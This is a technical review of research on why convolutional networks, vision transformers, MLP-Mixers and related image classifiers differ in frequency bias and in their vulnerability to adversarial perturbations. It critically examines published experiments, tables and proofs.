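| Filter, in a row of 32 pixels | Energy at 0–4 cycles | Energy above 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Blur (1, 1, 1) | 71% | 29% |
| Detail filter (−1, 2, −1) | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| The blur applied twice | 88% | 12% |
| The blur applied three times | 94% | 6% |

The blur and the detail filter are equally short. A short filter must have a broad spectrum, but most of its energy can be at either low or high frequencies.

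Theorem 1 in the preprint makes the stronger claim that shrinking the filters in a linear convolutional network concentrates more of β's energy in high frequencies. The proof first uses the inequality to show that each short filter has at least a minimum amount of high-frequency energy, and treats a rise in this minimum as a rise in the energy itself. It then extends this to the whole stack by asserting that the stack's low-frequency share of energy is at most the product of the individual filters' low-frequency shares.

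For the blur, the second step wrongly implies that two layers, each with 71% of its energy at low frequencies, have at most 51% there when combined. The true figure is 88%. The product inequality correctly limits the size of the stack's low-frequency part, but its share also depends on the stack's total size, which can shrink much more. The supplement to the 2024 journal version, *Translational Symmetry in Convolutions with Localized Kernels Causes an Implicit Bias*, by Caro, Ju and colleagues, repeats this step. The theorem's definition of β also omits the final fully connected layer, which can strengthen or weaken any frequency that the filters let through.

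Exact results for simple networks point to the same gap in the argument. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the smallest sum of squared weights that a two-layer linear network needs to produce a given β. With one-pixel filters, the most local kind possible, the cost is proportional to the ordinary L2 norm of β. That is the same preference as in a fully connected network, with no bias towards any frequency. For two-pixel filters and inputs of D pixels, the cost is

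$$2\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} \frac{|\hat\beta[k]|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi k/D)}}$$

A positive α favours low frequencies, and a negative α favours high ones. The formula treats low and high frequencies symmetrically, so which it favours depends on the data. For a single training image, Jagadeesan and colleagues report that the solution is low-pass or high-pass depending on the image. The formula implies that it is low-pass when neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, as they do in photographs.

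With more images, the same calculation applies to a weighted difference between the two classes. That difference can be mostly fine detail even when every image is smooth, so short filters could still lead to high-frequency features on some datasets. Short filters also can't isolate a single low frequency as sharply as full-width filters can, which is some reason to expect a broader spectrum. Neither point proves that training will favour high frequencies.

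### Filter width and weight sharing in trained networks

Ortega Caro and colleagues tested the effect of filter width by training linear networks with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They then measured how much of the learned weights' energy fell outside a central band of frequencies about 15 coefficients wide. Networks with narrower filters had more energy outside the band, and the difference was greater with three hidden layers than with one.

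The proof could not establish these results, because along one axis even a three-pixel filter is too wide for the uncertainty inequality to guarantee anything about this band (3 × 15 is more than 32). Extra layers would have reduced the high-frequency share if the networks had learned blurring filters, so training must have favoured filters that pass fine detail.

The evidence for the first part of the hypothesis is weaker. If small-filter networks kept the bias toward few frequencies, their learned weights should have sparse spectra. A simple measure of sparsity is the sum of the Fourier magnitudes divided by their L2 norm, which is lower for sparser spectra. Ortega Caro and colleagues report average norms for one-hidden-layer linear networks, which give ratios of about 2.9 for full-width filters, 4.1 for fully connected layers and 5.2 for small filters. The small-filter network therefore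 has the least sparse spectrum of the three by this measure.

They also trained locally connected networks, which use filters of the same small size but learn separate weights for each position. The perturbations against these networks had less high-frequency energy than those against ordinary small-filter CNNs, especially in deep models. The push toward high frequencies therefore requires weight sharing as well as small filters. The uncertainty argument does not easily explain this difference, because the filters are the same size in both kinds of network. Weight sharing also makes a CNN respond similarly to shifted images, which may affect its robustness for reasons unrelated to frequency.

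Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on five datasets in the published version of the work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*. They measured the half-power frequency, below which half of a spectrum's energy lies. It was higher for small shared filters than for full-width filters on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). This pattern did not hold on MNIST or FashionMNIST (simple greyscale pictures of clothing). The preprint had also reported no difference between the architectures on MNIST.

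Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in MNIST. On that account, small filters help a network learn fine detail that predicts the label but do not create a preference for fine detail in every dataset. The published abstract overstates the effect by describing it as independent of the training data.

### Signals hidden in chosen frequencies

Natural images contain useful information at many frequencies, so it is hard to tell whether a network favours a band or that band simply contains more information. To separate these explanations, Ortega Caro and colleagues generated a fixed random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class and added it to every training and test image of that class. They confined the patterns to a low, middle or high ring of frequencies, at 10–20%, 40–50% or 80–90% of the maximum frequency. A network that learned the patterns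 could label every image correctly from them alone.

| Linear network | No signal | Low ring | Middle ring | High ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters, one hidden layer | 41.8% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small shared filters, three hidden layers | 42.5% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected, three hidden layers | 42.2% | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Full-width filters, three hidden layers | 40.1% | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
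| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 41% | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

All the networks found the low-frequency signal, but only the three-layer network with small shared filters made full use of the other two signals. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis. All of these architectures can represent a linear classifier that detects the signal, so the difference must come from how they train.

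The advantage is almost as large for the middle ring as for the high ring, so it extends well beyond the finest detail. It may partly reflect faster learning, because Ortega Caro and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and trained for a limited time. A network with a low score might have found the signal later. Comparisons between rings are less meaningful because the researchers made the high-frequency signal a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one to keep the task difficult.

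The networks in the table are linear, although Caro and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that the bias extends to nonlinear networks. An earlier variant in the preprint included networks with activation functions and used a signal that occupied a random tenth of all frequencies. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 97.8% with small filters, from 52.4% to 87.2% with full-width filters and from 48.5% to only 54.9% with fully connected layers. This supports a link between convolution and sparse frequency signals in nonlinear networks, but it does not test for a preference for high frequencies.

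The evidence linking learned features to attacks is also experimental. In a linear network, the gradient that an attack follows comes directly from the learned weights, so the frequency spectra of the weights and the attack should be closely related. Ortega Caro and colleagues found rank correlations between these spectra of only 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for nonlinear ones. They suggest that the match is weak because an attack needs only some of the features to change a label. For L-infinity attacks, the sign function probably weakens the match further because it discards the size of each weight.

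### Patches as convolution filters

Ortega Caro and colleagues then trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide and attacked them with PGD. The perturbations had more low-frequency energy than those for a ResNet-18. Among the ViTs, smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations. This fits the results on filter width, because a patch embedding is a convolution whose filter is as wide as the patch and moves one patch at a time.

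The comparison between ResNet-18 and the ViTs depends on how long ResNet-18 was trained. Ortega Caro and colleagues write that they stopped training it near 80% test accuracy to match the ViTs, which reached 78.4% to 80.1%, but their accuracy table lists ResNet-18 at 92%. In another experiment, they found that perturbations against a ResNet-18 moved from low to high frequencies as the network trained. If they attacked the 92% version, part of its difference from the ViTs may therefore come from longer training.

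Filter width cannot explain the whole difference. A ViT with two-pixel patches has narrower filters in its first layer than a ResNet-18, yet its perturbations were lower in frequency. The ResNet applies small filters in many layers, whereas the ViT applies them only once, so depth may matter more than the width of the first filter. Changing the patch size also changes the number of tokens, which falls from 256 to 16 on 32-pixel images when patches grow from two pixels to eight.

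In a second experiment, which changed less of the network, Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch position its own embedding weights and kept the patch size the same. Every ViT built this way had lower-frequency perturbations than its ordinary counterpart. The change lowered accuracy by several points with 2-pixel and 8-pixel patches. With 4-pixel patches the two versions were almost equal, at 80.2% and 80.1%, so a difference in accuracy does not explain the shift in frequency for that pair.

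This is useful evidence about the patch embedding. The attention layers had the same design in both versions, so their tendency to smooth tokens does not explain the shift by itself. But without sharing, each set of embedding weights learns from only one patch per image instead of all of them. The frequencies could be lower because fine patterns are harder to learn from fewer examples. The published version does not include this experiment.

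Caro and colleagues also tested twelve pretrained ImageNet models. CNNs had the highest half-power frequencies, while hybrids of convolution and attention fell between the CNNs and the ViTs. ViTs with 32-pixel patches had more low-frequency energy in their perturbations than those with 16- or 8-pixel patches. The ViT with 32-pixel patches and the ResNet-50 are well matched on ordinary images, with accuracies of 80.7% and 80.5% in the supplement.

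Paul and Chen, and *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, had reported the opposite, with lower-frequency perturbations for ResNets than for ViTs. The studies used different trained models, and a perturbation's spectrum also depends on the attack. The conflict is hard to resolve because Caro and colleagues list attack budgets for the five small datasets but not for ImageNet. The claim that CNNs attract higher-frequency attacks is better supported on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

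### Does a lower-frequency network resist attacks better?

According to the preprint's abstract, wider filters or an architecture without convolution reduce the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The evidence is a table of PGD success rates on CIFAR-10, which were 99.7% for the ViT with four-pixel patches, 99.9% for one of the ViTs with unshared embeddings and 100% for every other network.

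Each attack ran for 1,000 steps with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 31 times the 0.001 at which Shao and colleagues found their clearest ViT advantage. An attacker can break every network at this budget, so the success rates cannot be used to rank the networks. The attack success rate would be 100% both for a network that fails at 0.5/255 and for one that fails only at 4/255.

Testing with smaller perturbation budgets would separate the networks, as would measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each one. Ortega Caro and colleagues also ran the Brendel–Bethge attack, which searches for such minimal perturbations, so they could have ranked the networks. The published abstract drops the statement about overall susceptibility, and the supplement has no table of success rates.

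*Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) uses Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem to argue that the bias can change robustness in linear networks. For images at the margin, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length 1/‖β‖₂, and a fully connected network learns to maximise this length. A two-layer network with full-width filters instead maximises 1/‖β̂‖₁, which is the size of the smallest successful perturbation when size is measured by the largest single Fourier coefficient. Which architecture is more robust therefore depends on how the size of the attack is measured.

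Larger filters have also been associated with higher robustness in nonlinear CNNs. *First line of defense* (2024) reports that widening first-layer filters to 15 by 15 pixels improved accuracy at every attack strength tested, as did adding more filters. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a ViT and a ResNet with RepLKNet, a CNN with filters up to 31 pixels wide. RepLKNet kept more accuracy than either model as the budget increased, under both PGD and FGSM, a single-step gradient attack.

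The PGD test with varying budgets used only five steps, so a stronger attack might change the ranking. RepLKNet also differs from a ResNet in more than filter width. Even so, its result is a reason to doubt that a CNN needs attention to match a ViT's robustness. Attributing the improvement to frequency would require varying only the filter width, measuring both the perturbation spectrum and the smallest successful perturbation, and checking whether changing the spectrum by other means had the same effect.

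## What do MLP-Mixer comparisons show?

An MLP-Mixer splits images into patches and mixes information globally, as a ViT does, but it uses the same mixing weights for every image instead of attention. A Mixer should therefore show much the same frequency pattern as a ViT if patches or global mixing produce that pattern, and look more like a CNN if attention does.

The Mixer also tests the smoothing account. Softmax makes every attention weight positive, which is why attention averages, but a Mixer's weights can be negative. In the earlier example, attention turned two tokens with values 1 and 0 into 0.75 and 0.25. A Mixer could give each token a weight of 1.5 for itself and −0.5 for the other. The values would then become 1.5 and −0.5, which doubles the difference instead of halving it.

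A ViT and a Mixer differ in more than attention. The Mixer learns separate mixing weights for each position, needs no position embeddings, and classifies the image from the average of its final tokens instead of from an extra class token. A difference in their adversarial sensitivity therefore isn't necessarily due to attention.

### How well Mixers resist small attacks

Benz, Zhang and colleagues compared ViTs, MLP-Mixers and CNNs in a workshop paper, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, and extended the work in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. They attacked public models on 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition. Some of the ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, while both Mixers were trained only on standard ImageNet.

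| Model | Extra training data | Accuracy before attack | PGD success at 0.1/255 | PGD success at 0.3/255 | Carlini–Wagner, mean L2 | DeepFool, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 90.7% | 22.6% | 63.6% | 0.468 | 0.425 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 85.6% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 0.408 | 0.308 |
| Mixer-B/16 | None | 86.2% | 29.5% | 63.4% | 0.375 | 0.339 |
| Mixer-L/16 | None | 80.0% | 41.1% | 67.3% | 0.297 | 0.377 |
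| ResNet-50 | None | 93.0% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 0.371 | 0.287 |

With an L-infinity budget of 0.3/255, slightly above the smallest Shao and colleagues used, PGD succeeds about as often against Mixer-B as against the pre-trained ViT-B, and much less often than against ResNet-50. The fairest comparison uses the ViT-B trained without extra data, because it, Mixer-B and ResNet-50 have nearly equal accuracy on the standard ImageNet test (76.7%, 76.5% and 76.1%). Mixer-B is slightly more robust than this ViT under the same attack, so a network doesn't need attention to resist small L-infinity attacks as well as a ViT does.

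At 0.1/255, Mixer-L seems to do worse than ResNet-50 because it is less accurate on unperturbed images. Benz and colleagues suggested that Mixers might be unusually vulnerable to very small perturbations, but their success rate is the share of all images misclassified under attack, including those misclassified beforehand. Without an attack, Mixer-L misclassifies 20% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassifies 7%. If the attack never corrects a mistake, it fools Mixer-L on about 26% of the images that the network had classified correctly, and ResNet-50 on about 31%.

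The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks both search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so a larger average perturbation means a more robust network. The Mixers have a much smaller advantage under these two attacks. Mixer-B is almost level with ResNet-50 under Carlini–Wagner and 18% ahead under DeepFool. Each average is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and taking the lower one for each model gives 0.425 for the pre-trained ViT-B, 0.339 for Mixer-B, 0.308 for the ViT-B without extra data and 0.287 for ResNet-50. By this measure, the two ViTs differ more from each other than Mixer-B does from ResNet-50.

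Under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, the Mixer's robustness is closer to the CNN's than to the ViT's. Over 100 images, the L2 perturbation required to fool the network averaged 3.98 for the pre-trained ViT-B, 1.97 for Mixer-B and 1.74 for ResNet-50. These perturbations are several times larger than those from the gradient-based attacks, so the results may partly reflect how hard it is to search for small perturbations on each network.

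Shao and colleagues also found that the Mixer's robustness was closer to the ViT's under unfiltered attacks. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, robust accuracy was 39.8% for ViT-B/16, 34.5% for Mixer-B/16 and 13.2% for ResNeXt-50. It was 20.4% for DeiT-B, which uses attention and, like the Mixer, had no extra training data. Attention therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage over a Mixer. This comparison doesn't show that replacing attention improves robustness, however, because DeiT-B also had a different training recipe and was more accurate on ordinary images.

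*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) has the best-controlled comparison of a ViT and a Mixer. It trained ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 on ImageNet with the same augmentation, type of optimiser and 100-epoch schedule. Its worst-case score counts an attack as successful if any of several methods fools the network. At the smallest budgets, which included 0.5/255 for L-infinity attacks, the ViT scored 22.3% and the Mixer 19.9%. This 2.4-point gap is smaller than the 4.1-point gap in ordinary accuracy (66.7% for the ViT and 62.6% for the Mixer). Attention therefore made little difference to robustness once the training was matched.

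### Which frequencies Mixers use

Benz and colleagues also measured accuracy on images with either high or low frequencies removed. As they removed more of the high frequencies, the CNNs lost accuracy faster than the ViTs. When they removed low frequencies instead, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. They concluded from both tests that the Mixers followed the CNNs' trend more closely than the ViTs', regardless of absolute accuracy.

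The longer version adds that the Mixers declined less sharply than the CNNs on low-pass images, but more sharply than the ViTs at filter bandwidths from 60 to 180. That range corresponds to cut-offs of 30 to 90 cycles per side if bandwidth means the full width of the filter.

One sentence in the longer version describes CNNs as "more biased towards low-frequency features". This is almost certainly a mistake, because it contradicts the abstract and conclusion, which both associate CNNs with high frequencies, and the workshop version has no such statement.

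If Mixers use frequencies much as CNNs do but resist PGD much as ViTs do, then frequency reliance doesn't explain the difference in robustness between Mixers and CNNs. Benz and colleagues still used the filtering results to explain why CNNs are less robust than ViTs, reasoning that high-frequency features are easier to attack. By that reasoning, the Mixers should have been nearly as vulnerable as the CNNs, but they were not nearly as vulnerable at 0.3/255.

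This argument is weaker because the workshop comparison used ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and Mixers without that extra data. The extra data may have helped the ViTs recognise objects without fine detail, or made them better at handling unfamiliar pictures in general. The longer version also tested 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow. The pre-trained ViT-B kept 58.9% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for Mixer-B and 39.2% for ResNet-50. The ViT's advantage on filtered images may therefore partly reflect a general tolerance of altered pictures.

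Extra data alone does not produce the ViT pattern. The comparison included ResNets pre-trained on 940 million tagged photographs, and Benz and colleagues still described the CNNs as relying more on high frequencies. PGD at 0.3/255 succeeded against the pre-trained ResNet-50 90.2% of the time, slightly more often than against the ordinary ResNet-50. But pre-training could affect a ViT or a Mixer differently, and the comparison did not include a Mixer trained with extra data to test this.

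### Filtered attacks on a Mixer

Shao and colleagues included Mixer-B/16 in their filtered attacks, which keep only one part of a finished perturbation. The accuracy that remained after the high-frequency part of the attack was:

| Budget ε | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 66.3% | 56.6% | 47.7% |
| 0.003 | 53.1% | 32.5% | 17.1% |
| 0.005 | 44.0% | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 33.4% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

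At the smallest budget, the Mixer is about halfway between the ViT and the CNN, but at a budget of 0.01 it is only 3.4 points above the CNN and almost 27 points below the ViT. This resembles the filtering result, where the Mixers also behaved more like CNNs.

However, given the discrepancy in the published table, the Mixer may have been tested with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the PGD used on the other two networks. At a budget of 0.001, the Mixer's accuracy under unfiltered attacks was 41.9% with PGD and 34.5% with AutoAttack, a difference of 7.4 points. The ViT and the Mixer differ by 9.7 points in the high-frequency test at the same budget, so the choice of attack could account for most of that gap.

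The low-frequency results have the same problem, but here a stronger attack would make the Mixer look worse. Under the attack used, it still did better than the ViT at the larger budgets. At a budget of 0.01, the Mixer kept 60.0% accuracy and ViT-B/16 kept 55.8%. At 0.1, they kept 59.8% and 49.6%, even though the Mixer had started from a slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images. These figures don't suggest that large patches and global mixing make a network weak against low-frequency attacks, but as with other filtered attacks, they don't establish that the Mixer is stronger in that band.

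Caro and colleagues also attacked pretrained ImageNet models built from MLPs. The perturbations against these models had energy distributions similar to those against the hybrids, falling between those for the CNNs and the ViTs. Networks without attention or ordinary convolutions therefore also fall in the middle on this separate measurement, although the models' training was not matched.

### One perturbation for every image

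A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. In the longer version of their work, Benz and colleagues made one for each of eight models, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255, and tested each pattern on all eight.

| Network under attack | Success of its own pattern | Success of patterns made for other models |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 11.8–42.1% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 98.6% | 95.3–96.3% |
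| Mixer-L/16 | 98.9% | 95.6–96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 26.0–63.3% |

The Mixers fail on more than 95% of images no matter which model was used to make the pattern. Taken at face value, this is a serious weakness, because an attacker could make one pattern on an unrelated public model and use it against any image.

The success rates against the Mixers vary strangely little. Excluding patterns made for the Mixers themselves, the rates range from 95.3% to 96.0%, although the patterns came from two ViTs and four ResNets. Perturbations made for individual images on the same six models fooled the Mixers only 23.6% to 50.5% of the time, despite a larger budget of 16/255. Mixers therefore do not fail on every perturbation of this size.

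The fixed mixing weights might explain part of the result. Because the patch embedding is linear, a universal perturbation adds the same set of vectors to the tokens of every image. A Mixer's first mixing layer combines those vectors with the same weights each time, apart from rescaling by a normalisation layer. In a ViT, the weights depend on the image, so the perturbation's effect may vary more. But a CNN's weights are fixed too, and the CNNs did not fail in this way. Fixed weights also don't explain why patterns made for very different networks work almost equally well.

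An error in preparing images for the Mixers could also produce nearly constant failure. For example, wrongly scaled inputs would make them misclassify most images regardless of the pattern. The published results don't establish that this happened. Repeating the test with no perturbation and with random noise of the same size would help settle the question, but the table includes neither control.

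The longer version offers no clear explanation. It reports that the patterns for ViTs and Mixers contain visible tiles, which the researchers attribute to the patches, and that the Mixers' patterns look less smooth than those for ViTs and CNNs. The Mixers' patterns could therefore contain more high-frequency energy, but the researchers judged them by eye and did not measure the spectra. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (2022) cites the vulnerability in its review of earlier work, then examines whether attacks made on a Mixer fool other networks. Without an independent replication, the result is too uncertain to support a claim about frequency or attention.

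### Separating patches from attention

Two robustness results fit an explanation based on large patches or global mixing better than one based on attention. Tang and colleagues found that the adversarial robustness of Swin, which uses attention but has small patches and local windows, was more like that of CNNs than that of ViTs. Mixer-L/16, which has large patches and global mixing but no attention, ranked fifth of 49 networks in their worst-case test, behind four transformers.

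Transfer attacks also suggest a connection between ViTs and Mixers. In Benz and colleagues' tests at 16/255, perturbations made for individual images on ViT-B/16 succeeded against Mixer-B/16 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.4% for those made on ResNet-50. The two patch-based networks may have learned similar features. Alternatively, the perturbations may transfer because they line up with the same grid of 16-pixel patches, in which case the result would be little evidence about frequency.

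The frequency results are harder to attribute to one component. Mixers use the same patches as ViTs, but they behaved more like CNNs on filtered images and fell between the two in the other tests. Patches and global mixing therefore don't seem enough to produce the full ViT pattern. The ViTs in the main frequency comparisons also had extra training data, so it is too early to conclude that attention accounts for the rest.

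*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) tested VMamba, another alternative to attention. VMamba divides the image into patches and scans them in four directions, updating a running summary. Information can travel across the whole image, and the updates depend on the image's content, but the network computes no softmax attention. The paper used a cosine-transform mask to limit PGD perturbations to high or low frequencies.

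VMamba stayed above 90% accuracy under low-frequency attacks at budgets up to 16/255, much like Swin and ConvNeXt, while the ViTs lost the most accuracy. Under high-frequency attacks, all the networks lost accuracy quickly, but the ViTs kept the most. VMamba's mixing depends on the image's content, as a ViT's does, so content-dependent mixing is apparently not enough to produce the ViTs' pattern of sensitivity. Swin's result suggests that attention is not enough either, at least within local windows.

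Attention combined with large patches and global mixing could still be responsible. VMamba, Swin and ConvNeXt all shrink their grids in stages, whereas a standard ViT keeps one coarse grid throughout. But Malik and colleagues used public models, and their ViT-B had the advantage of pre-training on ImageNet-21K. A better test would apply band-limited attacks to a ViT and a Mixer with the same training. Tang and colleagues have released such a pair but did not run a frequency test on it.

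## Are transformers more vulnerable to low-frequency and phase attacks?

The frequency explanation also predicts a weakness in ViTs. If they rely on low frequencies, attacks on those frequencies should damage them more than they damage CNNs. Shao and colleagues' filtered attacks couldn't test this properly. A better test optimises the attack for the chosen frequencies from the start. Researchers had run such attacks on CNNs before ViTs existed, and the CNNs proved vulnerable.

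### Low-frequency attacks on CNNs

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the Carlini–Wagner method. At each step they took the cosine transform of the gradient and kept only the lowest frequencies.

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Values the attacker can change | Success rate | Mean squared change, relative to the full attack |
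|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 5.6 |

The lowest eighth of the frequency range reaches about 14 cycles per side, slightly less than Shao and colleagues' low-frequency block. Within that range, Guo and colleagues fooled the ResNet-50 on every image, whereas a ResNeXt-50 in Shao and colleagues' low-pass test kept about 60% accuracy even at the largest perturbation budget. The two experiments limit the perturbation differently, but this contrast would be expected if filtering a finished attack understates the damage low frequencies can do.

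Restricting the attack on ResNet-50 to the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the coefficients increased the mean squared change it needed by a factor of 2.5. If the network's gradient were equally strong at every frequency, the factor would be 64 under a linear approximation. By the same approximation, about 40% of the gradient's energy lay in those low-frequency coefficients. This estimate is rough, because the Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't always find the smallest perturbation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that CNNs are sensitive mainly to fine detail.

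A smaller search space might make any attack easier, whichever frequencies it contains. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* by comparing low, middle, high and random sets of cosine frequencies, each with the same number of coefficients. They used an iterative gradient attack with momentum against several ImageNet CNNs. The low-frequency attack always outperformed the other three, so the advantage came from the frequencies themselves. However, the low-frequency set in their main comparisons was broad, reaching 64 cycles per side in a 299-pixel image.

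Against an ordinary CNN, the unrestricted attack was more effective than the low-frequency one. The low-frequency attack had an advantage only against defended networks, which were about as vulnerable to it as undefended ones. Sharma and colleagues found no such advantage on CIFAR-10, where an attack on an adversarially trained network succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all frequencies and 37.0% when it could use only the lowest quarter in each direction. They suggested that a 32-pixel image has too narrow a range of frequencies for the restriction to help.

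### An attack on pixels, magnitude or phase

CNNs are therefore vulnerable at low frequencies too, and the prediction about ViTs has to be that they are worse. Kim, Kim and Lee tested this in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, which they released in 2022 and published in 2024. To avoid the bias against CNNs that they suspected in ordinary pixel attacks, they built an attack that can also change the magnitude or phase of each wave in the image:

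$$X' = \mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{\mathrm{clip}_{0,\infty}(M \odot \delta_{\text{mag}})\, e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}}\right)$$

M and φ are the magnitudes and phases of the original image X. A magnitude attack multiplies each magnitude by a factor, a phase attack adds an angle to each phase, and a pixel attack adds a number to each pixel. The inner clip stops magnitudes from becoming negative, and the outer clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The main experiments use one kind of perturbation at a time.

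The attack looks for a small change that raises the network's error by minimising

$$\text{Loss} = \lambda \, L_2(X', X) - \mathrm{CE}(f(X'), y)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, f is the network and y is the correct label. A large λ makes the attack favour small changes. Kim, Kim and Lee used eight values of λ from 1 to 1,000,000. For each one they ran Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step for every variable, for up to 1,000 iterations, and stopped early if the loss did not improve for five in a row.

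An angle and a pixel value have different units, so a common budget for the three attacks would mean little. Kim, Kim and Lee compared the finished images instead, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and the attacked image. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

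| PSNR | Root-mean-square change in pixel values | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 0.032 | 8.1 |
| 40 dB | 0.010 | 2.6 |
| 45 dB | 0.0056 | 1.4 |
| 50 dB | 0.0032 | 0.8 |
| 60 dB | 0.0010 | 0.26 |

Shao and colleagues' smallest budget, 0.001, corresponds to a PSNR of at least 60 dB. Perturbations with equal PSNR can differ in visibility, since Sharma and colleagues could see low-frequency perturbations at an L-infinity budget of 16/255 but not perturbations unrestricted in frequency. Kim, Kim and Lee therefore repeated the comparison with three measures designed to follow human judgements of image quality and found similar trends.

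### Which attack works best on which network

Kim, Kim and Lee attacked public versions of ResNet-50, ResNet-152, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, Swin-B and DeiT-S. With large enough changes, every attack fooled every network almost all the time. With smaller changes, the pixel attack was strongest against both ResNets, and the phase attack was strongest against both ViTs and Swin-B.

Which family looked more robust also depended on the attack. Where success rates were fairly high, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under the pixel attack, but more vulnerable under the magnitude and phase attacks.

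When the perturbations were very small (above about 45 to 50 dB), the transformers' disadvantage mostly disappeared. The ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets under the magnitude and phase attacks, and all the transformers were more robust than the ResNets under the pixel attack. The early reports of a ViT advantage used perturbations in this range, so Kim, Kim and Lee's results don't contradict them. The results suggest that the transformers' extra vulnerability to phase attacks appears when the typical change to a pixel is more than about one brightness step.

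Differences in training data don't seem to explain the main pattern. The ResNets were trained only on standard ImageNet, while the main ViTs and Swin-B were pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, but the appendix reports similar trends among models trained only on standard ImageNet. The extra data did change the size of the effect. Below 45 dB, the pre-trained ViT-B was more robust than a ViT-B without the extra data, especially under the magnitude and phase attacks, but above 45 dB it was more vulnerable.

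DeiT-S shows more directly that training can change the pattern. Its designers trained it by distillation, meaning that it learned partly from the outputs of another network, here a CNN. The pixel attack was the strongest against this DeiT-S, as it was against the ResNets. When Kim, Kim and Lee tested a DeiT-S trained without distillation, the phase attack was the strongest, as it was against the ViTs. The two versions have almost the same architecture (the distilled one has an extra token for learning from the CNN), so self-attention and patches don't by themselves make a network weakest against phase attacks.

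### Where the phase attack puts its changes

Kim, Kim and Lee took the Fourier transform of the difference between the original and attacked images to see which frequencies the phase attack disturbed. The changes were mostly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-S. This fits the frequency explanation, but the attack that worked best on DeiT-S was the one that worked best on ResNets, even though its phase perturbations had the low-frequency pattern of a ViT. Evidently, the frequencies that an attack disturbs don't determine which kind of attack a network resists.

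A further experiment divided the frequencies into ten regions and limited the phase attack to either the lowest two or the highest one. Against ViT-B, the unrestricted attack was the strongest, followed by the low-frequency attack and then the high-frequency one. This order suggests that some of the useful changes lay at middle frequencies. Against ResNet-50, the high-frequency attack was stronger than the unrestricted one.

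In the ResNet-50 result, the optimiser failed to find the best unrestricted attack. That attack must be at least as strong as the high-frequency attack, because an unrestricted attacker can leave the low frequencies alone and make exactly the same changes. The same logic applies to phase and pixel attacks. A pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack produces, by adding the difference between that image and the original. When the phase attack beats the pixel attack on a ViT, it has found a perturbation that the pixel attack missed.

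Attacking magnitude, phase and pixels together was no more effective than attacking pixels alone on any network. On the ViTs, the phase attack was stronger than the pixel attack, and the combined attack could have matched it by changing only phase. Kim, Kim and Lee attribute the poor results of combined attacks to the difficulty of optimising more variables at once.

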